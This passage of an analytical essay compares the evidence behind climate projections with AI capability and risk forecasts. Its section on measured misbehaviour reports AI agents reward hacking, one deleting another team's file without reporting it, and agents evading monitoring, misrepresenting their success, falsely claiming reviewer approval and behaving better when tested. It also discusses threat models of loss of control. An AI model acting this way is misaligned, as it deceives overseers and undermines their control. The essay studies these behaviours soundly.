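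For decades, this work hardly narrowed the estimated range for climate sensitivity. An early estimate of 1.5 to 4.5°C was still roughly the IPCC's range when Edwards and Crucifix were writing. Then *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) used Bayes' rule to combine process studies, the instrumental record and ancient climates. Suppose each of these three lines of evidence is three times as likely if sensitivity is 3°C as it is if sensitivity is 5°C. If the three are independent, together they favour 3°C by 27 to 1. If two of them share a hidden error and so count as one, the ratio is only 9 to 1, so the result depends on how independent the evidence is.

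Sherwood and colleagues found that a value below 2°C was hard to reconcile with any of the three lines of evidence, and that the ice age was strong evidence against values above 4.5°C. Their 66% range was 2.6 to 3.9°C. Their 90% range was 2.3 to 4.7°C, which widened to 2.0 to 5.7°C when they allowed for several of their assumptions being wrong. The Sixth Assessment Report gave similar ranges of 2.5 to 4°C (likely) and 2 to 5°C (very likely).

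These estimates also depend on judgement. Sherwood and colleagues warn that each kind of evidence needs structural assumptions that nobody can prove, and that most scientists fully understand only one or two kinds. Later studies have produced both lower and higher estimates. Nicholas Lewis, in *Objectively combining climate sensitivity evidence* (2022), redid the analysis with different data and statistics and got a median climate sensitivity of about 2.2°C. Hansen and colleagues, in *Global warming in the pipeline* (2023), got 4.8°C, arguing that the ice age was colder than most reconstructions suggest. Myhre and colleagues reported in 2025 that climate models with low sensitivity do poorly at reproducing the recent satellite-measured growth in Earth's energy imbalance, which counts against Lewis's estimate. These differences are large for anyone planning a carbon budget, but even Lewis's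 figure implies substantial warming.

### Why an ensemble's spread is not a probability

Modelling groups around the world run the same experiments on their own climate models. If 20 out of 50 models warm by more than 4°C, that doesn't mean the chance of such warming is 40%, because the models aren't a random sample of all possible models. Groups borrow code from each other, and nearly all of them represent clouds with simplified formulas because clouds are smaller than the grid cells the models use. If ten models share one cloud formula, a simple tally of models counts that formula ten times.

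Shared errors also limit how much averaging models can reduce error. If N models have errors of typical size σ, and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N). With 30 models whose errors are independent, this is 18% of a single model's error. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 72%, and adding a thousand more models would only lower it to 71%. The spread among models can also understate the uncertainty, because an error common to all of them doesn't show up as disagreement.

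About a fifth of the last generation of climate models had a climate sensitivity above 5°C, mostly because of changes in how they simulated clouds. Other evidence suggested that these models were too sensitive. For example, CESM2, a prominent American model, simulated an ice age more than 11°C colder than the pre-industrial climate. The IPCC had previously based its warming projections mainly on the raw spread of the models. For this generation, it gave more weight to models that reproduced recent warming and also used simple models adjusted to match its own assessment of sensitivity. Hausfather and colleagues, in *Climate simulations: recognize the 'hot model' problem* (2022), warned that researchers who download the raw results and average them will still exaggerate the warming.

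Researchers can also correct an ensemble by finding something observable, such as the height of low tropical clouds, that varies with climate sensitivity across models. They then measure it in the real world and favour the models that match. With dozens of related models and thousands of possible measurements, some of these relationships will be coincidences. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* calls for testing them rigorously.

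The IPCC also separates how probable something is from how good the evidence is. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. So there can be up to a one in three chance that the true value is outside the likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. "Confidence" runs from very low to very high and depends on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. The IPCC had high confidence in the bottom of its very likely range, 2°C, but only medium confidence in the top, 5°C.

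AI risk estimates usually don't include a judgement of how strong the evidence behind them is. A 10% chance of catastrophe might summarise several kinds of evidence or might be one person's hunch, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

### How fast AI capabilities are growing

AI developers noticed around 2020 that a language model's errors fall in a regular way as they add computing power and data. Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted this scaling law:

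L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

L measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and D is the amount of training text. Doubling N shrinks the second term by 21%, but the 1.69 stays the same however large the model gets. The formula has helped companies plan training runs that cost many millions of dollars.

The formula is still a curve fitted to data, and nobody has derived its exponents from established theory the way physicists can calculate the heating from carbon dioxide. It predicts errors on text, which is quite different from predicting whether a model can run a laboratory or break into a bank. It also doesn't cover training on problems with checkable answers, which has produced much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics.

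METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures something closer to useful work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long a human expert takes on tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, although people often describe it as how long AI can work on its own. The AI usually finishes much faster than the human.

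METR pays experienced professionals to attempt the tasks, runs each AI agent six times on each one, and fits a curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 40 hours and β is 1, the model's 80% horizon is 10 hours, and its 99% horizon is only about 24 minutes. A company that needs near-perfect reliability might therefore see much less progress than the 50% horizon suggests.

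In May 2026, METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours because it had too few long tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The average doubling time since 2019 is seven months.

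Over five years, the faster pace would increase the length of tasks about 100,000-fold instead of 380-fold. If the tasks took one person a working week at the start, they would take 2,000 years by the end. It isn't clear what such a task would be, so the measure will probably stop making sense before then, whatever happens to AI.

In an outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The time horizons themselves were less certain, since one plausible systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had given its hardest tasks to its best human testers, which could also distort the doubling time.

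Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that, across 228 tasks and 26 AI models, tasks that took people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that took two minutes. Increasing the length of tasks AI could do from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller achievement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Fast progress through the first range would be weak evidence about progress through the second.

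The tasks are also tidier than most real work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes METR's trials of models on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it depends less on any single set of tasks. *The Epoch Brief* of November 2026 gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, up from 169, and Epoch later reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since late 2024. The index is good evidence that progress is broad, but nobody knows at what score, if any, a system would become hard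 to control.

### What measured misbehaviour shows

Capabilities matter for loss of control only if a system uses them against people's intentions. Researchers now measure this behavior directly, mostly through reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score without properly doing the job.

The security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. Under "Loss of control", it lists reward hacking results for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

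GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Small differences between models mean little because the uncertainty is large. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, also scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. But a gap between 1% and 60% is too big to be chance. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so developers can't train on them. It also sells private tests to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself.

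In these results, some of the most capable models do the least reward hacking, so it isn't an unavoidable feature of capable AI. This supports the view that ordinary engineering will keep AI under control. But even a model that cheats in only 0.8% of runs would cheat about 8,000 times in a million similar tasks.

Other studies suggest that the behaviour isn't confined to one company's tests. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% of them, and of agents misrepresenting their success in about another 2%. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewer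 had approved their work. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases of agents clearly acting against users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overstepping and deception. The list shows that such incidents happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often, because no one counts the sessions without incidents.

These figures depend on how well cheating is detected. The US standards agency NIST describes its figures on benchmark cheating as what its current tool detected, and accepts that it may have missed some cases. If newer models hide their cheating better, a falling rate could be a bad sign. Models might also behave better when they recognise a test. Comparing rates in secret tests with those in ordinary use would help distinguish real improvement from these other explanations.

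None of this directly measures loss of control. Of the three conditions in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the tracker mainly tests propensity, in settings where the opportunity for harm is small. An agent that deletes a file to finish a task hasn't shown that it would or could resist being switched off. Anthropic reported in August that models which learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. This is some evidence of a connection, but no one has measured how often minor cheating leads to serious misbehaviour.

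### Where judgement enters models of AI risk

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote the best-known formal argument, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). It has six premises about the years up to 2070, and he gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan, understands its situation and outperforms people at important tasks: 65%.
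- People have strong incentives to build and use it: 80%.
- Building versions that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building versions that do but still look attractive to use: 40%.
- Some systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
- The problem grows until humanity permanently loses power: 40%.
- That outcome is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities gives about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Estimates from the reviewers he invited ranged from under one in a million to more than 75%, although they were all responding to the same argument.

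Splitting the estimate into premises shows how much each kind of evidence could change it. If recent progress made the first two premises certain and the other figures stayed the same, Carlsmith's original estimate would rise from 5% to just under 10%. Better data on capabilities couldn't raise it further. The rest depends on how hard alignment is and whether people would contain a failure, and his figures for those are judgements.

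The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project tried to capture more of the argument than a single list of premises can. Its summary report (2022) describes a map of uncertain claims that affect each other, including how AI might reach human level, how suddenly it might improve and whether particular safety methods would work. Users can change one probability and see how it affects the rest of the map. The map allows for more than one route to disaster, but people still have to choose the claims, decide how they connect and supply the probabilities. The project made much more progress on the map than on the probabilities, and the result is mainly useful for finding out where two people disagree.

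### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. A computer model behind it estimated when AI could replace the best human programmers, partly by extending METR's trend. The blogger and computational physicist titotal criticized the model in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025).

The main target was a version of the trend in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, then n doublings take 10T(1 − 0.9^n) months. This total approaches 10T as n grows, so with a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

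The starting point therefore has surprisingly little effect on the predicted date. On this curve, going from a horizon of 15 minutes to one of a working month takes about 28 months. If today's horizon were a thousand times shorter, it would take 39 months, only 11 more. On an ordinary exponential trend, the same change would add about 45 months. So the predicted date depends much more on the assumed shape of the curve than on measurements of what AI can do today. *The practical value of flawed models*, a mostly sympathetic response to the critique, also singles out this curve as suspicious.

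Two arguments give some support to faster-than-exponential growth, though neither shows that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last. A person who can manage a one-year project may need few new skills to manage a two-year one, and AI that helps with AI research could speed up progress.

titotal also objected that the model's curves fit past data poorly. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the dispute to how closely a model has to match the past, and considers titotal's standard too strict in places. Climate modellers don't always meet a pure version of it either. A German group deliberately lowered its model's climate sensitivity to match the observed warming, so the match is no longer independent evidence that the model is right. But climate modellers can then test the same model on rainfall, volcanic eruptions or the ice age. AI forecasters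 have only a few years of data, most of it about the trend they are trying to extend.

The forecasters corrected some of the problems in June 2025 and later replaced the model. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their estimates for full automation of coding about a year and a half earlier (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). They used new data from METR, but Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought such automation would require, from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

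In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon would be enough to automate coding, or whether any finite one would be. The update added methods based on companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Under even the most aggressive version of their August model, this had less than a 4% chance of happening. They now think AI will probably be able to replace human AI researchers during 2027.

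People should revise forecasts often as they learn, and these forecasters publish their reasons. But a parameter that changes because one AI model seemed impressive is less well established than the heating effect of carbon dioxide. The forecasters' own model, like the models people offered Cowen, also doesn't cover whether people could control the result.

These forecasters worry about a feedback loop that resembles those in the climate. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits it into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks recent evidence strongly supports the first stage but only slightly supports the second, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold progress back. Climate scientists can estimate each feedback separately, and the total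 is small enough for warming to settle at a new level. Researchers don't yet know whether the AI loop would settle down or keep accelerating.

### GATE and the missing half of the chain

Epoch AI's GATE (2025) is the closest AI has to the climate-economy models that governments use. Its makers call it an integrated assessment model, and it works in a similar loop:

- Investors choose how much to spend on computer chips and on research into better hardware and software.
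- Together these determine the "effective compute" available, meaning computing power adjusted for more efficient software.
- As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the tasks in the economy.
- Automation raises output, which leaves more money to invest in AI.

A key parameter is the effective compute needed to automate every task. Its role is roughly that of climate sensitivity in DICE. Researchers can estimate climate sensitivity using evidence from ice ages and a century of measurements, but they have no comparable data for this parameter, and its plausible values differ by many powers of ten. Users can explore the consequences of different values, but this is a poor way to get a forecast.

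GATE also has no term for harm from AI systems acting against instructions or escaping control, whereas DICE has a formula for climate damage, though a weakly supported one. A modeller could easily add such a term to GATE, for example a small annual chance of disaster that rises with automation. But no data exist to set its size, so the result would only reflect what the modeller already believed.

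### Which links are comparable

Climate projections and AI forecasts both start from something measurable, emissions in one case and investment in the other, and both depend on decisions that are hard to predict decades ahead. Strong data support the relationship between carbon dioxide and warming, and the relationship between computing power and AI capabilities. But only the relationship between carbon dioxide and warming also has a theory that explains why it should hold outside the range people have observed. For this reason, someone can reasonably trust a projection of warming in 2100 more than a projection of AI capabilities in 2035.

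The final steps of the two forecasts are alike only in that nobody has observed them. Economists can at least estimate climate damage from the effects of heat today, but there are no partial cases of a permanent loss of control over AI from which anyone could confidently extrapolate the harm.

Results about one AI system may also not apply to the next, which could behave better or worse, unless researchers understand what caused them. Gray Swan found that Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. Climate scientists don't have this problem, because a carbon dioxide molecule behaves the same way every year, so measurements from the 1950s are still useful.

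Experiments could provide some of that understanding. Developers could train several versions of a model that differ only in how much their training rewarded cheating, then check whether serious misbehaviour rises in proportion. They could also build models with known bad aims and measure how often monitoring catches them as the models get more capable. A steady relationship across several generations of models would support AI forecasts in some of the ways that process studies support estimates of climate sensitivity. Incident reports would be more useful if companies also published how many tasks their agents had performed, so that outsiders could calculate rates. The most convincing evidence would be predictions, made before a new model comes out, of how often it will misbehave and how well overseers will catch it. If those predictions kept coming true, AI risk forecasts would come closer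 to climate projections in how well they are supported, whether the results were reassuring or alarming.

In the IPCC's terms, confidence in each link is roughly as follows:

| Link | Theory | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions to carbon dioxide in the air | Strong | Continuous measurements since the 1950s | Very high |
| Carbon dioxide to global warming | Strong, weakest on clouds | Process studies, thermometers, ancient climates | High for 2.5 to 4°C per doubling |
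| Warming to regional effects | Strong for heat, weaker for rainfall | Ensembles and observed trends | High for heat, often low for local rainfall |
| Regional effects to economic damage | Weak | Studies of weather, harvests and income | Low for totals at 4°C |
| Computing power and data to AI capabilities | Partial, mostly fitted curves | Scaling laws, METR's time horizons, Epoch's index | High for continued progress over the next year, low for judgement tasks |
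| Capabilities to delegation | Ordinary economics | People already delegate tasks to agents | High that it will grow, low on how far |
| Delegation to behaviour against instructions | Weak | Gray Swan's tracker, real coding sessions, incidents | High that it happens, low on future rates |
| Behaviour against instructions to loss of control | Very weak | Indirect evidence from tests and incidents | Very low in any particular probability |
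| Loss of control to catastrophe | Very weak | Arguments and scenarios | Very low in any particular probability |

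## How past climate and AI forecasts have turned out

Climate scientists have published projections of global temperature since 1970, so people can check the older ones against decades of measurements. Most AI forecasts with clear outcomes date from 2022 or later. On the whole, climate models have predicted warming fairly well and forecasters have underestimated AI progress, but neither record includes a catastrophe.

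### Seventeen temperature projections

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues tested past climate projections in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020). They searched papers from before the early 1990s for projections that gave both future temperatures and future carbon dioxide levels. They found 14 and added the main projections from the IPCC's first three reports. They compared each projection with measurements from its publication until 2017, or until the projection ended. They counted a projection as a match if the 95% confidence interval for the gap between projected and measured warming included zero.

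Ten of the 17 matched. Four projected too much warming and three projected too little.

A temperature projection can go wrong because the model misjudges how Earth responds to greenhouse gases, or because the modellers assume the wrong emissions. The first is an error of physics and the second is mostly an error about society. To separate them, Hausfather and his co-authors worked out how much warming came with each unit of extra heating:

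implied response = 3.7 × warming / extra heating

The 3.7 is the study's figure, in watts per square metre, for the heating from doubled carbon dioxide. The result approximates the warming expected by the time carbon dioxide has gradually doubled. This is less than climate sensitivity because the oceans take a long time to warm. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched observations.

The best-known example is the 1988 projection by the NASA scientist James Hansen, which featured in testimony to Congress. The scenario he considered most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%. Part of this error arose because the scenario overestimated growth in the extra heating that causes warming by 27%, mainly by assuming too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. Per unit of heating, the model overestimated warming by about 21% (1.54/1.27), which is within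 the margin of error.

The correction can look like an excuse, since a city planning a sea wall cares about the actual temperature. But a projection is conditional on its emissions path, so this is the right way to test the physics. (Errors in the paths are a separate problem, and modellers have now retired their old worst case, as Hausfather, Peters and Forster explain in *On the death of RCP8.5*.)

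Correcting for the actual heating doesn't always improve a projection's score. Hausfather and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no change. One projection from 1970 scored 0.91 on temperature but only 0.41 after the correction. Several models of that period left out the time oceans take to warm, which made them too sensitive, and every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which gave them too little heating. These errors roughly cancelled out. Across all the projections, the average score was 0.69 both before and after the correction, so the four extra matches don't mean that the typical error shrank. Uncertainty about the actual heating probably makes a match easier to get.

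The seventeen projections also amount to fewer than seventeen independent tests. Five come from two papers by Hansen's team, and all of them cover overlapping decades on the same planet. Still, the modellers of the early 1970s predicted the warming from physics when the world seemed to have been cooling for decades, and extending the recent trend would have missed it.

### The warmth of 2023 to 2025

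More recent temperatures have been harder to explain. In 2023, record warmth arrived well before the peak of that year's El Niño, a recurring warm phase of the tropical Pacific that temporarily raises global temperatures. Scientists have since debated whether global warming has sped up.

Global warming has probably accelerated. Hausfather (2026), in *How not to detect warming acceleration*, puts the rate at 0.18°C per decade from 1970 to 2012 and 0.35°C per decade from 2012 to 2025. The later estimate has a wide uncertainty range, 0.26 to 0.45°C, because a few unusually warm years can skew a 13-year trend. Foster and Rahmstorf (2026), in *Global warming has accelerated significantly*, found a statistically significant increase after removing the estimated effects of known natural factors. Jin and Pu, in another recent paper, also report a significant doubling of the rate. Hausfather agrees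 with Jin and Pu that warming has sped up, but objects that their test would often find acceleration in simulated climates that have none.

Faster warming doesn't necessarily count against the models. According to the Potsdam Institute's *Significant acceleration of global warming since 2015*, Foster and Rahmstorf consider the acceleration within the scope of current climate modelling. Scientist Rebellion's *Global warming is accelerating* quotes Hausfather as saying it largely matches simulations in which greenhouse gas emissions rise slightly while countries quickly clean up sulphur pollution, which reflects sunlight. If so, part of the surprise again came from how societies changed their emissions.

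Hausfather (2026), in *State of the climate*, reports that Earth's energy imbalance, the gap between the heat the planet absorbs and the heat it releases, has risen from about 0.5 watts per square metre in the 2000s to about 1.25 over the past decade. This rise gives little support to the view that climate models exaggerate warming.

November 2026 was 2.05°C warmer than pre-industrial levels in one major dataset, the first month above 2°C. Hausfather (2026), in *The first month above 2C*, attributes this to a record El Niño on top of long-term warming of about 1.5°C. A single month is poor evidence about the long-term trend.

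### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The extinction estimates of 0.38% and 3% came from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts, argued about them in teams and could then revise them, with prizes for persuasive reasoning.

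Nobody can reward a correct forecast of extinction, so the organisers rewarded people on long-range questions for predicting what other participants would say. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that this encourages accurate forecasts only if extra effort brings people closer to the truth. Otherwise it may just reward people who know what their own group thinks.

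Forecasters within each group disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while another quarter put it at 0.25% or less, below the superforecasters' median. For extinction from any cause, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives medians of 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters.

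Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong.

The choice of participants may matter too. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out. Wording can also greatly change the estimates. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the question used odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. Experts are presumably less affected by wording, but it's not clear how much less.

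By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
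| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off. All four results depended on the same surge in language models, so it is probably more accurate to treat them as one surprise, which favours the experts' view of AI progress by about 2.5 to 1. Multiplying the probabilities as if the results were independent would give a ratio of about 65 to 1.

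Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The superforecasters' caution about new technology made their forecasts more accurate here but less accurate on AI. Across all questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change or predicting that current trends would continue. The old climate models easily beat the no-change rule. The comparison is a bit unfair to the forecasters, because many tournament questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which "no change" is hard to beat.

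### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared his own forecasts and those of superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and the public with 18 months of results. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. AI reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

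The largest miss was probably in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

Company leaders' forecasts, by contrast, were slightly too early. In Todd's judgement, things they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

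By contrast, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath, for example, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The big exception was a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 62% and AI scored 82%.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest public predictions" about AI. By August, five had been settled, and four of those had failed because they expected events too soon, including claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. These failures are compatible with Todd's results, because the loudest predictions tend to come from the most excited people, while a survey median reflects the middle of the group. Choosing which list of forecasts to cite can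 therefore make AI look overhyped or underhyped.

Something like the climate correction would help here. Forecasters may have underestimated AI because companies spent more than expected, or because each dollar bought more progress than expected. Only the second would mean that they had misjudged the technology itself. Higher spending was certainly part of the reason. In 2022, the median superforecaster thought the most expensive training run by 2024 would cost $35 million, but OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, probably cost about $60 million to train.

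AI systems have also quickly become good forecasters, which makes forecasts of ordinary events much cheaper. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.26 points per question higher than the ten best bots, which is a statistical tie. A year earlier the gap was about 20 points. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says researchers still need to learn how far the bots' skill declines on less traditional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another. A question about extinction risk would be at least as far from the traditional kind.

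### From early links to late ones

The temperature record tests the link between carbon dioxide and warming, but it gives no direct evidence about whether an economy would cope with a 4°C rise. Benchmark forecasts test how quickly computing power and data turn into capabilities, but not whether people could correct or stop a capable system that acted against them. So it's a mistake to argue that climate collapse is likely because the models got the warming right, or that AI doom is likely because capabilities arrived earlier than forecast.

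However, the links aren't completely separate. A superforecaster who gave AI a low extinction risk partly because advanced AI seemed far off should raise that estimate when AI arrives faster than expected. A survey after the tournament gives some idea of how much. The superforecasters who answered it had a median estimate of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. When they assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would exist by 2070, their median rose to 1%. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

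If superforecasters became certain that AGI was coming by 2070, their estimate might rise by a factor of about four. That factor may be too high, since the second question covered extinction from any cause. The experts' estimate would still be six times the superforecasters', compared with nine times before, so most of the disagreement is about what happens once AGI exists, which the benchmark results can't settle.

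Even so, the increase could affect policy. Multiplying the tournament's 0.38% by the same factor gives about 1.7%, above the 1% break-even probability in the earlier example. A superforecaster who had opposed that precaution might now support it without accepting the experts' view of the danger.

The superforecasters' risk estimates deserve less trust for two other reasons. Because they misjudged how fast AI would improve, they also misjudged how long governments and companies have to prepare. And their misses on AI benchmarks were all in the same direction, so they may generally expect the future to resemble the present. That assumption works well for most geopolitical questions but badly for a technology that is improving exponentially.

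The best evidence on the other side is that participants' short-range accuracy in the tournament had almost no correlation with their views on long-range risk. The most accurate quarter weren't clearly more or less worried than the rest. Cautious forecasters have also been right so far in expecting little social change, which is a later step than benchmark scores. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. The final steps also depend on how governments, armies and companies would react to a dangerous system, and superforecasters have a better record on politics than AI researchers.

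On balance, the superforecasters' low estimates deserve somewhat less trust than they did in 2022, particularly where their stated reason was that advanced AI was a long way off. That doesn't justify adopting the experts' 3% instead, because although the experts were less wrong about AI benchmarks, nobody has tested their forecasts about loss of control.

### Correcting for horizon

Some of the old climate projections cover 40 years, while most of the AI forecasts cover one to three years, so a direct comparison is misleading about both.

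Climate projections need a long test because warming is slow. At 0.2°C per decade, the trend takes about 20 years to add as much warming as a large El Niño does in its peak month. Hausfather and his co-authors left the IPCC's 2007 projection out of their main analysis because ten years of data couldn't show much about its accuracy. Climate models might seem poor if judged only on 2023 to 2025, and AI forecasters might seem excellent if judged only on their 2025 FrontierMath forecast.

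An AI forecast can clearly fail within a year, but success over one year doesn't show that the same method works over 20. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on questions that resolve within about two years. Detailed AI forecasts with even a five-year horizon are rare. One is "What 2026 Looks Like", a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*. He has now graded it in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

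The long-range AI forecasts that have already resolved are also a misleading sample, because those with distant dates can only have resolved by being too slow. If someone predicts a breakthrough in 2054 and it happens in 2026, the prediction was too late, but no one can show that it was too early until 2054.

Climate projections have a 40-year track record, but that doesn't fully support a projection for 2100, which is 74 years away. Trusting such a projection also depends on the physics behind it. AI forecasts for 2100 have neither a long track record nor a comparable theory.

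### What could change people's minds by 2030

Hausfather gives a 96% chance that 2027 will be the warmest year on record, at around 1.7°C. That forecast will resolve quickly but provide little evidence about whether the underlying trend has sped up, because the record El Niño makes a hot year likely either way. The following years will be more informative. If warming has continued at 0.35°C per decade since 2012, 2030 should be about 0.3°C warmer than if it had stayed at 0.18°C. If temperatures return to the slower path after El Niño fades, that would suggest much of the recent jump was temporary. If they stay near the faster path, it will be harder to argue that the models exaggerate warming.

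Forecasts of when warming will cross 1.5°C are hard to check as soon as the predicted year arrives. According to Sinclair (2026), in *Big if True*, Foster and Rahmstorf expect the crossing by 2030, and Jin and Pu by 2028. But the IPCC defines warming as a 20-year average. The average for 2029 would include temperatures up to 2038, so in 2030 scientists would still have to forecast the later years.

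An El Niño in 2027 might provide a separate test for people who accept the warming but doubt the damage. If heat has only a level effect, countries that lose output that year should have mostly caught up by 2030, whereas if it has a growth effect, they should still be behind. A single El Niño is an imperfect guide to permanent warming, and wars or recessions could easily obscure the result, but it would be evidence about one of the weakest parts of the climate argument.

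One of the tournament's AI questions was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. A yes would favour the experts' view of capabilities by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters' by only 1.09 to one (99/91). Other questions due in 2030 cover employment and software's share of the US economy. If AI keeps beating forecasts on benchmarks while employment hardly changes, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that capabilities affect society slowly. A sharp fall in employment would count against it.

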